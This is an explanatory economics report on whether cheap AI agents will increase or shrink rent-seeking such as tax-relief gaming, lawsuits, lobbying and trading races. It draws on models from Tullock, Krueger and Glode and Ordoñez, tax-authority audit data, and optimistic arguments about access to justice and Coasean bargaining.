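# AI agents and the cost of rent-seeking: tax avoidance, lawsuits, lobbying and regulatory gaming

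## What rent-seeking is and what AI agents make cheaper

In economics, rent-seeking means spending resources to win or keep a gain that comes from a rule, ruling or privilege rather than from producing something of value. Companies do it when they lobby for a tariff or fight over a permit, and households do it on a smaller scale when they rearrange their affairs to benefit from a tax rule. Most of the work is reading rules and writing documents, which AI agents now do for a fraction of what it used to cost.

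Suppose a city grants a single licence to run a ferry, worth $1 million to whoever holds it. Two firms claim it, and each pays lawyers $300,000. The court awards it to one of them. The licence is still worth $1 million, but $600,000 of skilled work has gone into deciding who owns it. The winner gains $700,000 and the loser loses $300,000, so their combined gain is $400,000 instead of $1 million.

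The extra profit from the licence is a *rent* because it comes from having a permission that nobody else has, and would exist even if the ferry were no better than the last. Hiring lawyers to get it is rent-seeking. The million dollars is the *prize*, the money value of what the rivals are fighting over. The dispute is a *contest*, in which rivals spend to raise their chance or share of a prize and nobody gets the spending back. *Rent dissipation* is the share of the prize used up by all the rivals' spending combined, here 60 per cent. The contest's *decisiveness* is how strongly an edge in effort changes the odds of winning, and it determines how much a further $10,000 of legal work would help either firm.

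Each firm has good reason to spend $300,000, because at even odds its expected winnings are $500,000. If both had spent $30,000, the odds would have been the same and $540,000 of work would have been free for other uses, but a firm that cuts its budget alone will probably lose the ferry. The loss is the lawyers' time, which could have gone into something that somebody wanted for its own sake. The fees themselves are only a transfer from the firms to the lawyers.

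### Where the idea came from

The American economist Gordon Tullock set out the argument in 1967, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*. He began with a puzzle: economists of the time disapproved of monopoly, but their estimates of its cost to society were close to zero. Two estimates for the United States came to 0.07 and 0.01 per cent of national output. The standard method counted only the purchases that customers gave up because the price was too high. It treated the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers to owners, which does not make society poorer overall.

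Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its competitors disappeared, and could make them disappear by investing $99. The firm would make the investment, and its accounts would show a profit of $1. An economist who looked only at the accounts would conclude that the monopoly was harmless, and would miss the $99 spent to obtain it. Theft is wasteful in the same way, because the stolen money still exists but the time the thief spent stealing it and the effort the victim spent protecting it are lost. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, stress that this loss comes before the transfer, while several would-be thieves are planning, so it includes the efforts of those who end up with nothing.

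Anne Krueger, who had not seen Tullock's work, coined the name in 1974 in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*. The paper studied countries that rationed imports by licence and described how the waste depended on the way officials allocated the licences. When officials allocated them in proportion to factory capacity, firms had reason to build plant they did not need. When they allocated them in proportion to importers' applications, too many small importers stayed in business. When they used their own judgement, firms moved to the capital or hired the officials' relatives. Krueger estimated that rents equalled 7.3 per cent of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone equalled about 15 per cent of Turkey's output in 1968.

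To get from the size of the rents to the size of the waste, Krueger used a short piece of algebra. Assume that people leave farming to chase licences until the average income from importing, counting those who fail to get a licence, has fallen to the farm wage *w*. If *D* people do the real work of distributing imports and *S* people only seek licences, total income from importing is then *w*(*D* + *S*). The distribution work itself costs *wD*. What remains is the rent:

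*R* = *w*(*D* + *S*) − *wD* = *wS*

The rent therefore equals the earnings that the licence-seekers gave up elsewhere, and the whole prize has gone into the contest.

That result depends on open competition for the licences, and later writers doubt that real contests often produce it. Hillman and Long report that Tullock saw much less rent-seeking than the size of the available rents would predict. The effort is hard to measure directly because few people record it and winners tend to credit their own merit. Krueger had also noted that most rent-seekers do not think of themselves as such, and that the activity is usually one part of an ordinary business. The size of a prize roughly limits what sensible rivals will spend, but it is a weaker guide to what they actually spend.

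*The economic theory of rent seeking* (Tollison, 2012) excludes two things from the definition. Competing for profit with a better or cheaper product, however fiercely, is not rent-seeking because it creates value. A bribe is not rent-seeking in itself because it transfers money without using up resources. Krueger would add that the prospect of bribes leads people to spend years studying and waiting for government jobs that attract bribes, and those years are a real loss.

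In *Entrepreneurship*, William Baumol (1990) looked beyond single contests to how a society uses its talent. He argued that enterprising people are always present, and that the rules of the game decide whether they do productive or unproductive work. He counted among an entrepreneur's possible innovations the discovery of "a previously unused legal gambit" that diverts rents to whoever exploits it first. He also listed litigation and tax avoidance among the main threats to productive enterprise at the time, though he was careful not to claim that either was growing. If he is right, AI moves talent towards rent-seeking only if it helps more there than in productive work, since a tool that makes lawsuits cheaper to bring also makes ferries cheaper to design.

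### Complying, claiming, gaming and fraud

Baumol also saw that it is hard to discourage unproductive activity without discouraging legitimate activity too. Some antitrust suits are meant to hobble a competitor and others are justified, and a rule that deters the first kind may well deter the second. The same problem arises in nearly every field in which people submit documents to an authority, because four different activities produce documents that look alike.

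Britain, for example, gives companies tax relief for research and development. To qualify, a project must seek an advance in science or technology by trying to resolve an uncertainty that a professional in the field could not easily work out. A software company might file a claim on £200,000 of programmers' wages, with a two-page description of the project.

*Complying* is doing what a rule requires and proving it. Since August 2023 the company has had to send additional information with its claim. The expense of assembling it is a *compliance cost*, which is the cost of finding out what a rule requires, doing it and proving it.

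*Claiming* means asking for what the law already grants. The programmers did spend a year on a problem that nobody in their field knew how to solve, and Parliament intended the relief for companies like theirs.

*Gaming* is describing facts in a way that fits the wording of a rule in order to collect something the rule was not meant to give. Here the programmers did routine work, connecting one ordinary system to another. Whoever wrote the description noticed that the test depends on "uncertainty" and presented every delay as an instance of it, without writing a false sentence. *Tax avoidance*, which means lowering tax through arrangements that the taxpayer claims are lawful, is often gaming in this sense. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) describes avoidance as keeping to the letter of the law but not its spirit.

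*Fraud* is deliberate misrepresentation. The project never took place, or the programmers never worked on it.

The two pages could be worded identically in every case, but the money spent on writing them should be judged differently in each. Compliance spending helps achieve whatever the rule achieves, so if the rule is worth having, the paperwork is part of its cost. Spending on a justified claim is the cost of delivering a benefit that the legislature chose to provide. Tullock's argument applies fully to gaming and fraud, because the effort goes into moving money to people nobody meant to receive it, and the tax authority spends more trying to stop them.

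Even then, such spending is not necessarily waste. Tollison argues that a door lock is productive because it protects property, and resources yield more when their owners are secure in them. Locks and lawyers are wasteful only to the extent that a society could feasibly do without them and put the resources to better use. One estimate of the American total for 1985 came to almost half of national output, largely because its definition was broad enough to include locks, insurance, police and the military. In the ferry case, too, one of the firms may have been in the right. People have more reason to build ferries when courts usually find the rightful owner, and some of the $600,000 paid for that incentive.

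An exercise by the British tax authority shows how hard it is to sort the documents in practice. HMRC (2023) drew a random sample of 500 research claims by small and medium-sized businesses for 2020–21 and set out to audit each one in full. About half contained some fault. In a quarter of the claims, the company had done no qualifying research, but the auditors had no specific sign of attempted fraud. In another 19 per cent, the research was real but the company had claimed too much for it, and in 2 per cent the company had misread the law. Fewer than 10 per cent of the claims showed indicators of fraud.

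For the quarter of claims that contained no research, an auditor can establish that the work did not qualify. It is harder to establish whether the company knowingly stretched the definition or believed its paid adviser, which more than nine in ten claimants have, so even a full audit cannot fully separate gaming from honest error. Estimates made without audits were much less accurate. HMRC had put error and fraud in the main scheme for smaller firms at 5.5 per cent of the scheme's cost, but raised the estimate to 24.4 per cent after auditing a sample of claims.

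American officials faced the same problem on a larger scale. In June 2024 the IRS, the federal tax agency, reported on more than a million claims, worth over $86 billion, for a pandemic-era credit for employers that kept their staff. Between 10 and 20 per cent showed clear signs of error. The agency considered the risk of error unacceptable in a further 60 to 70 per cent, which it had to review again before paying or rejecting them.

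Carelessness accounts for much more of Britain's unpaid tax than avoidance does. HMRC attributed 1 per cent of the shortfall in 2023–24 to avoidance and 12 per cent to differences over how to interpret the law. It attributed 35 per cent of the following year's shortfall to failure to take reasonable care. An AI assistant that only helped people fill in their forms correctly would therefore have plenty of work, and most of it would not be rent-seeking.

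### What an AI agent changes

In this report, an AI agent is a system built on a large language model that can use tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet or a filing portal, and can carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each step. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*.

Given the software company's accounts and project records, such an agent can search the statute, the official guidance and the published decisions for readings that favour the company. It can check each reading against the facts, then draft and file the claim. It can also answer the tax office's questions and, if the office refuses the claim, prepare an appeal or try a different reading next year. A good tax adviser does all of this too, but charges by the hour and has to divide their time among clients.

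AI agents make drafting, expertise and monitoring cheaper. Cheaper expertise, which includes knowing that a favourable reading of the rules exists, probably matters more than cheaper drafting, because advisers' fees used to make many small claims pointless. Nobody pays £2,000 to recover £1,500. Agents can also watch for rule changes, deadlines and rivals' filings all year round. In HMRC's sample, faults affected an estimated 78 per cent of the value of claims on spending below £10,000, against 13 per cent where the spending exceeded £1 million. If agents make small claims worth filing, they will add to the type of claim with the worst record, though they might also avoid mistakes that a hurried owner would have made.

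Other costs do not change. A court charges the same filing fee whether a law firm partner or a language model wrote the complaint. Whatever software drafts a research claim, a named company officer must still support it, and HMRC can still penalise the company if it is wrong. The *adjudicator*, meaning the court, agency or insurer that must read and decide on submissions, also has limited hours. HMRC more than doubled its staff for checking research claims over three years but could still examine only a limited number in detail. A submission's *processing burden* is the time and money that the adjudicator and the other side spend on it, and the sender bears little of this. Officials can use AI to sort and summarise submissions, but a judge who signs a ruling is still responsible for it.

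A *principal-aligned agent* faithfully pursues its principal's goals and considers other people's interests only when that serves those goals, which is close to what clients have always wanted from a lawyer. Both ferry companies could have such an agent, and neither agent would need to lie or break the law to do any of this.

Suppose each firm's agent does for $3,000 what its lawyers did for $300,000. If the firms stop there, the dispute costs them $6,000 in total, which frees $594,000 worth of effort for other uses. But each firm could also buy a hundred times as much legal argument on its old budget, and knows that the other can too. If both do, they again spend $600,000, their chances of winning are unchanged, and the court has a hundred times as much to read. In every field where people compete over rules and rulings, the question is whether total spending rises, falls or stays the same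 when the effort becomes cheaper, and who pays.

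## The case that cheaper gaming brings more of it

The pessimistic view is that when rent-seeking gets cheaper, people and firms do so much more of it that they spend a larger share of their resources fighting over wealth. Part of the reason is that many claims that were not worth an adviser's fee are now worth making. But costs are falling in productive work too, so it is not obvious why the balance between the two should shift. Baumol's reasoning suggests that it would shift only if AI helped rent-seekers more than it helped everyone else.

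*Technological Progress and Rent Seeking* (Glode and Ordoñez, 2024), published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2025, is the best theoretical support the pessimists have. Glode and Ordoñez argue that the condition is much weaker than that. In their account, firms will move resources into rent-seeking even when a new technology helps productive work far more, as long as it gives some help to both and every firm in the industry has it.

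### Why better tools favour taking

In the model, each firm divides a fixed stock of resources, such as its staff, between creating wealth and taking wealth from a rival. Its profit is the wealth it creates, minus the part its rival takes, plus what it takes from the rival. Taking includes suing wealthy defendants, lobbying officials and copying other firms' inventions.

Suppose two ferry companies have 100 employees each. A company puts a share *s* of them into running ferries and the remaining share *x* into legal and lobbying work against the other company. The ferry staff create wealth equal to *A*√*s*, where *A* measures how good their tools are. The square root means that each extra employee adds a little less than the one before. The legal staff capture a fraction of the rival's wealth equal to *φ*√*x*, where *φ* measures how good the tools for taking are. Company 1's profit is then:

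profit₁ = *A*√*s*₁ · (1 − *φ*√*x*₂) + *A*√*s*₂ · *φ*√*x*₁

The company will move employees from one job to the other until the last one would add the same amount to profit in either:

*A*(1 − *φ*√*x*₂) / 2√*s*₁ = *Aφ*√*s*₂ / 2√*x*₁

*A* appears on both sides and cancels, so better tools for running ferries don't change how the company divides its staff. The tools make its own ferry workers more productive, but they do the same for the rival's, which leaves the legal staff more to take. The company's return from both jobs rises in the same proportion.

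*φ* does not cancel out, because it raises the reward for taking on the right-hand side and lowers the reward for creating on the left. A company keeps less of what it makes when its rival is better at taking it. Since the two companies are alike, they make the same choice, and the equation reduces to √*x*(1 − *φ*√*x*) = *φ*(1 − *x*). The solution is √*x* = *φ*, so the share of staff who work on taking is *φ*².

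| Change in tools | *A* | *φ* | Staff on taking | Wealth each company creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.3 | 9% | 0.95 |
| Creating tools twice as good | 2 | 0.3 | 9% | 1.91 |
| Taking tools twice as good | 1 | 0.6 | 36% | 0.80 |
| Both twice as good | 2 | 0.6 | 36% | 1.60 |
| Both three times as good | 3 | 0.9 | 81% | 1.31 |

When both sets of tools become twice as good, each company moves 27 of its 100 employees from the ferries to legal work. Output still grows, but to 1.60 instead of 1.91. The 36 employees now doing legal work bring in nothing on balance, since each company takes 36 per cent of the other's wealth and loses 36 per cent of its own. But a company that sent all its legal staff back to the ferries while its rival carried on would make a profit of 1.28 instead of 1.60. If both did so, each would make 2.00.

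The last row is more alarming, because progress there leaves both companies poorer than they were with tools only twice as good. Glode and Ordoñez get a similar downturn in a numerical example that uses different curves in place of the square roots. But this is an extreme case, since solving their equation shows that output starts to fall only when firms already devote about four-fifths of their resources to taking, and no real industry is known to be near that. The more modest prediction, that rent-seeking uses up part of the gain from better technology, doesn't require firms to devote nearly so much to taking.

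The cancellation depends on both companies having the new tools. If only one of them had better ferry tools, it would put more staff on the ferries, because its rival would have no extra wealth to take. The argument therefore suits a general-purpose technology that anybody can buy. In their conclusion, Glode and Ordoñez name AI among the advances that have probably made both creating and taking easier. They also note that the American legal profession has grown faster than the population since the 1940s, and that lobbying has grown too. Both trends fit the model, though a richer country with more contracts and regulation would need more lawyers anyway.

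### When the prediction fails

The model's result depends mainly on the assumption that a firm can take more when its rival has created more. Glode and Ordoñez derive a general condition for this result. New technology can make an hour of taking more effective, and can also make profits depend more on taking. Firms shift towards taking if these two effects combined are proportionally larger than the same two effects for creating.

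They also give a case in which the condition fails, where the amount a firm can take depends on its own effort and tools but not on how much its rival has created. Better tools for creating then no longer increase the reward for taking. If technology improves those tools more than the tools for taking, firms move resources into productive work. If it improves both equally, the division of resources stays the same.

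The single ferry licence from the previous section is a fixed prize, worth $1 million whatever else the two firms do. For such a prize, Baumol's condition is right, and AI's effect on gaming depends on whether it helps lawyers more than it helps engineers. Over a longer period the prize is less fixed, because a ferry licence is worth more in a town that has grown rich.

Lobbying over public money meets the condition easily. In Glode and Ordoñez's sketch, the government taxes two industries at a fixed rate and shares the revenue between them, and each lobbies for more than half. When both industries become more productive, there is more revenue to lobby for. Tax avoidance is not among their examples, but much of it works the same way. If a company's income doubles, so does the tax it saves from a scheme that shelters a given share of that income.

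The prediction fits lawsuits less well. In the paper's version, a winning plaintiff collects the damages or everything the defendant has created, whichever is less, and the prediction holds when the damages are large enough. This describes a claim that would ruin the defendant, so the plaintiff collects more from a richer one. In most claims, the prize is fixed. A supplier who sues a solvent customer over a £5,000 invoice can win only £5,000, however productive the customer becomes, so the outcome again depends on which tools improve faster.

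The model also treats technology in general, and very little theory deals with AI and rent-seeking directly. In Zhang and Zhang's model (*AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking*, 2025), generative AI makes information more available, which reduces the profit from hoarding it, but also helps people manufacture misleading content. They assume that AI raises a market's transparency by a fixed amount *γ* each period and that each unit of rent-seeking lowers it by *δ*. Transparency can then settle at a constant level only if rent-seeking equals *γ*/*δ*, so that the two effects cancel.

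That formula follows from the bookkeeping alone and would be the same however profitable rent-seeking was. A tax on rent-seeking wouldn't change it either, although Zhang and Zhang go on to argue that such a tax would reduce rent-seeking. They simulate fake posts on a social media platform, where penalties and damaged reputations soon reduce the fakes almost to zero. They acknowledge that they had no large body of data for setting the model's parameters or checking its predictions. The paper is useful as a list of possible effects, but it adds little to the case that rent-seeking will grow.

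### The race for speed in financial markets

Glode and Ordoñez apply their model to high-frequency trading, in which computers place orders within tiny fractions of a second. Trading firms use their fast networks to provide a useful service as market makers, standing ready to buy from anyone selling and sell to anyone buying. They can also use the same networks to spot a large order on one exchange, race ahead of it to the next, buy the shares there and sell them to the original investor at a higher price. This practice, called front-running, moves money from the investor to the trader without creating any value.

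In the model, even firms that never front-run anybody divert resources from serving clients to protecting themselves. The Royal Bank of Canada, for example, built a tool that made the parts of a large order reach different exchanges at the same moment, so that nobody could race between them. Defendants, insurers and tax offices are in the same position in disputes over rules. They have to spend more when the other side's tools improve, even if they aren't trying to take anything.

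Economists have measured part of this race. Prices of related assets move together, so when the price of a share index jumps in Chicago, offers to trade elsewhere are out of date for an instant, and whoever reaches them first makes a profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim showed in 2015 that somebody profits even though everybody sees the news at nearly the same time, because exchanges process requests one at a time in the order they arrive. They estimated that one such opportunity, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index, is worth about $75 million a year.

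*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) estimates the total using nine weeks of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from the autumn of 2015. Ordinary market data record only the orders that succeed, but these messages also include the failures, such as an attempt to buy at an old price that arrived just too late, so they show both who won and who lost each race.

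Aquilina and colleagues found about 537 races a day between trading firms in each of the hundred largest British shares, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A typical race was worth about £2, but races made up more than a fifth of all trading in those shares, and six firms won over 80 per cent of them. The races cost investors about £5 for every £100,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would cut the cost of trading at short notice by 17 per cent, and that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

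The $5 billion figure, extrapolated from one exchange, estimates the prize firms compete for, not what they spend on cables, microwave links, hardware and programmers to win it. The study also covers a single period, so it cannot show whether the share of resources going into the race rose as the technology improved, as the model predicts. It does show that a race can persist after technology has made each trade extremely cheap. Within about a decade, firms went from measuring their advantage in thousandths of a second to measuring it in millionths and even billionths.

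Investors nevertheless gained from the change overall. Aquilina and colleagues note that electronic markets made trading clearly cheaper than it had been on trading floors. Most of the saving came in the early years, up to the mid-2000s. This would happen if racing gradually absorbed the benefits of better technology, but also if the easiest savings came first. So even in the pessimists' favourite precedent, technology did more good than harm, though less good than it could have done.

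The waste also had a cause that a regulator could remove, the rule that exchanges process orders first come, first served. The rule dates from the days of human traders, but computers made it worth exploiting. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges instead collect orders for a brief interval and process each batch together, so that arriving a millionth of a second earlier would no longer matter.

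### Loopholes that open faster than they close

Bruce Schneier, an American writer on computer security, expects the same thing to happen to rules of every kind. He defines a hack as a move that a system's rules permit but its designers neither foresaw nor wanted, which covers most of the gaming described in the previous section. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, Schneier (2021) argued that tax codes and financial regulations would be early targets because, like software, they take in facts and figures and produce an amount owed. He doubted that the IRS could cope with even dozens of new loopholes at once.

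In 2021 this was speculation about machines that did not exist. By spring 2026, AI models had become very good at finding security flaws in software. The makers of Firefox used one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 flaws, which they then fixed. Schneier argues in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) that the same searching and reasoning skills should find tax loopholes equally well. Shapiro, in *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026), also thinks machines can find gaps in the law before lawyers do.

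The argument rests mainly on how slowly flaws in tax law are fixed. A software company can release a fix within days, whereas a legislature usually takes years to amend a tax law, and the people who profit from the loophole lobby to keep it open. Schneier's example is carried interest, a rule that lets American investment managers pay a lower rate of tax on much of their income. It has survived for decades, although several administrations have tried to end it. The largest gains also go to those with the most money to shelter from tax. An ordinary person who found a tax trick might save a few thousand dollars, while a large bank and its clients could make billions, according to Schneier's *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026).

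In the ferry model, each new loophole raises *φ*, because an hour of tax planning now saves more than it did. But Schneier's evidence comes almost entirely from software, where an attacker knows within seconds whether a program has worked. A tax scheme works only if the authorities or a court accept it, and they may not decide for years, so an AI system has little to learn from. Schneier noted in 2021 that ambiguity protects most human rules for the time being, and he expects lawyers and accountants to go on sorting the workable ideas from the rest. He is confident that big investment banks are already running such searches in secret, but offers no evidence.

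Governments can also move faster than the example of carried interest suggests. A law passed in 2017 limited the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, Schneier describes how some Americans tried to pay their 2018 property tax early, and the IRS ruled before the end of December that in most cases this would not work. It could act quickly because the question was how to interpret the law. The same act contained a drafting error that left bereaved military families with unexpected tax bills of $10,000 or more. Everybody agreed that it was a mistake, but correcting it required legislation, which Congress had still not passed when Schneier wrote.

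Legislators could also use AI to search a bill for loopholes before they pass it. Schneier concedes that defenders may therefore have the advantage eventually, but he stresses the danger of the long transition, while the old rules are still in force. He also worries that, for political reasons, legislatures may not close the loopholes a search reveals.

Even if he is right, his argument is mainly about lost revenue, which is a transfer rather than wasted effort. An agent that finds a £10 million loophole in an hour uses almost no resources. Society loses resources when advisers defend the scheme, officials fight it, rivals copy it and companies rearrange real business to qualify for it. So loopholes could multiply and seriously harm public finances without any rise in total spending on tax planning.

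### How far the trading comparison goes

The most serious objection to the pessimistic case is that much legal and tax work has a productive side, unlike the race for trading speed. A justified lawsuit or research tax claim serves the law's purpose, but nobody outside the race benefits when one firm reacts to public news 5 millionths of a second before another.

The model does not determine how much of the work is of each kind. Glode and Ordoñez assume from the outset that the lawsuits in their example are "socially wasteful". They also recommend stronger property rights to discourage taking, and people need affordable lawyers to enforce them. If cheap legal help mainly stops others from taking, it lowers *φ*. In the ferry example, a fall from 0.3 to 0.2 would cut the share of staff who work on taking from 9 to 4 per cent and raise output from 0.95 to 0.98. Schneier, in *Six Experts on Reclaiming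 AI for the Public Good* (2026), also expects that AI could give more people access to the courts and make legislators less dependent on lobbyists.

Pessimists can reasonably reply that the same agent does both kinds of work. It will pursue an unpaid invoice for one client and stretch the definition of research in a tax claim for another, and their argument requires only that some of the extra activity is rent-seeking. The claims that become worthwhile when costs fall may also be worse than average, as the smallest research claims in HMRC's sample were.

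This reply supports a narrower conclusion than the pessimists' original one. There is good reason to expect better tools to draw in more effort when rivals fight over a gain that grows with other people's wealth and nobody else benefits, whichever rival wins. Outside those conditions, a rise in activity proves little by itself. Americans now file more lawsuits without a lawyer, and hospitals and insurers are using AI against each other in billing disputes. Whether that is waste depends on how many of the claims are justified and what it costs to find out.

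## The case that cheap expertise widens access and shrinks the rents

The optimistic view combines three independent arguments. Cheap expertise may let people collect what they are already owed. It may ruin the professions that profit from complicated rules, and with them the lobby that keeps the rules complicated. It may also let opponents reach a deal instead of paying to fight.

### Claims that nobody makes

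Low-income Americans get no legal help, or too little, with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems, according to *The Justice Gap* (2022), a report by the Legal Services Corporation, the country's largest funder of civil legal aid. The report draws on a survey of about 5,000 adults. The problems include disputes in which people may lose a home, a job or their children. Of those who had not sought help with at least one problem, 46 per cent said worries about cost were one reason. Some of these people would have lost anyway, but legal fees deter tenants with good cases as well as bad ones.

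People also leave benefits unclaimed. *Missing Out 2025* (Ghelani, Godoy and Hession, 2025) estimates that more than 7 million households in Great Britain are missing out on £24.1 billion a year in income-related benefits and social tariffs, which are discounted bills for people on low incomes. The BBC's *Seven million households missing out on benefits and support* lists the main barriers as lack of awareness, complexity and stigma. An AI agent could do a lot to reduce the first two, and helping people claim money that Parliament meant them to have is not rent-seeking.

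In the United States, about 19 per cent of the people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages, did not claim it for 2022, according to the IRS's *EITC participation rates by state*. But the IRS estimates that only 470,000 people who filed a tax return missed some or all of the credit, compared with 22 million who claimed it. Most of those who miss out therefore probably don't file a return, and a better tax assistant can't help people who never use it. Education credits look like a better target, because about 6 million taxpayers missed $6.3 billion of them, half as much as people claimed.

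Patients often don't appeal when an insurer refuses to approve treatment. In 2024, the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage, an alternative to the government's own health cover for older Americans, wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Only 11.5 per cent of those refusals were appealed, but 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Many of the other refused requests, about 3.6 million, were probably weaker cases than the ones that patients and doctors chose to appeal. On the federal insurance marketplace, customers appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims, and insurers upheld 66 per cent of the denials they reconsidered, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

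### Why good and bad claims arrive together

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model the choice that somebody with a legal claim faces. The person can hire a lawyer for a fee *p* and win with probability *π*ₗ, or sue alone and win with a lower probability *π*ₛ, or give up. Suing alone takes drafting work that costs the person *d* in time and effort, and AI reduces that cost by a fraction *a*. Suing alone is then the best choice for a claim worth *v* if

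(1 − *a*)*d* / *π*ₛ ≤ *v* ≤ (*p* − (1 − *a*)*d*) / (*π*ₗ − *π*ₛ)

Suppose a lawyer charges $5,000 and wins 80 per cent of the time, while a person suing alone wins 40 per cent of the time and spends effort worth $2,000. People will drop claims worth less than $5,000, sue alone over claims between $5,000 and $7,500, and hire a lawyer for anything larger. If AI reduces the value of that effort to $400, they will sue alone over anything from $1,000 to $11,500. The claims between $1,000 and $5,000, which people would otherwise have dropped, are the gain in access to justice that optimists have in mind. People with claims between $7,500 and $11,500 would have sued anyway, with a lawyer and twice the chance of winning.

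The same arithmetic also makes more weak claims worth filing. A person with a 5 per cent chance of winning alone used to need at least $40,000 at stake, and now needs $8,000. The threshold falls by four-fifths for strong and weak cases alike, so the quality of the new filings depends on how many of each people had been leaving unfiled.

Honest advice could improve the mix of cases filed. Suppose somebody with $6,000 at stake puts the chance of winning at 40 per cent when it is really 5 per cent. Without advice, this person sues, expecting to come out $400 ahead. An agent with the true odds would calculate an expected loss of $100, even if drafting cost only $400, and would advise against filing. It might advise filing if the other side was likely to pay something just to end the case.

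*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) distinguishes getting into court from getting relief there, though it treats being heard as valuable in itself. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (Colbert, 2026) argues that AI is filling a gap left by underfunded legal aid, but that information without a lawyer does not close it. In the model's terms, AI may lower *d* a lot and raise *π*ₛ very little.

Even if most of the new claims are good, somebody has to decide them. *The tool isn't the problem* (Butler, 2026) quotes Jennifer Bailey, a retired Florida judge, who calls AI the first opportunity in her lifetime to improve access to justice at scale. She adds that wider access will also "expand the demand for delivery of justice".

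Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to calling people without lawyers a burden on the courts. It argues that Shah and Levy, whose paper linked AI to a rise in self-represented cases, had not shown those cases to be any weaker. Economic hardship and a retreat by federal enforcement agencies could also explain part of the rise. The response also points out that companies use AI to file debt claims in bulk, hoping to win by default. If an agent helps a debtor answer one of these claims, the court has more to read, but the company no longer wins just because nobody replied.

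### Putting the gatekeepers out of business

In *AI vs the Rent Seekers* (Econlib, 2026), Max Molden argues that cheap advice could remove rents at their source. He starts from *The Rise and Decline of Nations*, in which the American economist Mancur Olson argued that stable societies gradually fill up with small groups defending rules that favour them. Small groups are easy to organise because each member has a lot to gain, while each member of the public loses too little to make resistance worthwhile. In Olson's account, it took shocks as severe as the devastation of Germany and Japan in the Second World War to clear such groups away. Molden hopes that AI could do it peacefully.

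His example is German tax law, which is so complicated that tax advisers can earn a good living from explaining it. This gives them a strong reason to lobby against simplifying it. If AI can apply the law at a fraction of the cost, advisers will earn less and have less to spend on lobbying, so a government that wants to simplify the law will meet less resistance.

Molden admits this sounds too easy. He expects the profession to demand a law that makes AI-prepared tax returns invalid unless a certified human has reviewed and stamped them, and to justify it on grounds of data privacy or liability. Such a law could preserve much of the rent, since advisers could charge for stamping returns that AI had prepared. Molden therefore sees AI as an opportunity that will be lost unless the public organises against the professions.

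American law firms offer an early test of his first step, the fall in advisers' income. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the largest firms grew by 13 per cent in 2025, although they billed almost the same number of hours as the year before. Inflation-adjusted household spending on legal services also stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. Companies had not moved the work to their own legal departments either, at least by 2024, when 29.0 per cent of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal industry, against 28.7 per cent in 2019.

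Cheaper competitors can even lead the best-known firms to raise their prices. Suppose a firm has 100 clients, of whom 50 would pay up to $1,000 for a job and 50 would pay up to $1,500. Ignoring costs, it earns the most by charging $1,000, which brings in $100,000 from all 100 clients. If cheaper firms with good AI tools then take 30 of the clients who would pay only $1,000, the firm earns more by charging the other 50 clients $1,500, for a total of $75,000, than by charging all 70 remaining clients $1,000, for a total of $70,000. Clients may also forbid their lawyers to use AI on sensitive matters, so top firms can keep some human work even if no rule requires human sign-off.

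This evidence does not refute Molden. In an October 2026 test, the best AI model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark of complex legal work, so clients do not yet have a complete substitute for a law firm. Routine tax returns are probably easier to automate than the work of an elite firm.

Molden's last step, from poorer advisers to simpler law, is harder to believe. Investment managers defend the carried-interest rule because it lowers their own tax, and they would still do so if advice were free. Molden himself lists tax officials and the politicians who can hand out favours among those who profit from German tax law. AI does not threaten the income of investment managers or politicians, and it may make their lobbying cheaper. A company that sold AI tax agents could also come to depend on complicated rules, as the advisers do now. Molden's argument works best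 for rules whose main defenders are the advisers.

### Settling instead of fighting

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that two sides in a conflict can reach the arrangement worth most to them jointly without a regulator, provided that bargaining costs little and both know what rights they start with. In the ferry dispute, each firm has an even chance of winning a $1 million licence and plans to spend $300,000 on lawyers, so each expects to gain $200,000. If the first firm instead pays the second to withdraw and takes the licence, any payment between $200,000 and $800,000 leaves both better off. With a payment of $500,000, each firm ends up with $500,000. Together they gain $600,000 more than they expected from the dispute, because they no longer spend that amount on lawyers.

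Many such deals never happen because of *transaction costs*, the expense of finding the other side, negotiating terms and enforcing them. Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, expects AI agents to remove most of these costs. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child asks diesel trucks to pay to drive down the street. Each truck's agent compares the charge with the cost of a detour and picks one.

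His planning example bears more directly on rent-seeking. Today, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building tries to influence the planning authority. In Krier's scheme, the developer's agent would instead offer the neighbours money, and the building would go ahead only if the developer would pay what they asked. Lobbying uses up resources, whereas compensation only moves money to the people who have to live with the building. To stop one homeowner from holding out for an absurd price, Krier suggests that residents privately state the least they would accept and let software combine the answers into a single offer.

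In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect agents to make transactions much cheaper. People give up haggling because it takes time, but an agent can carry on many negotiations at once and start bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. Shahidi and colleagues think the larger effect may come from things people would never have attempted without an agent.

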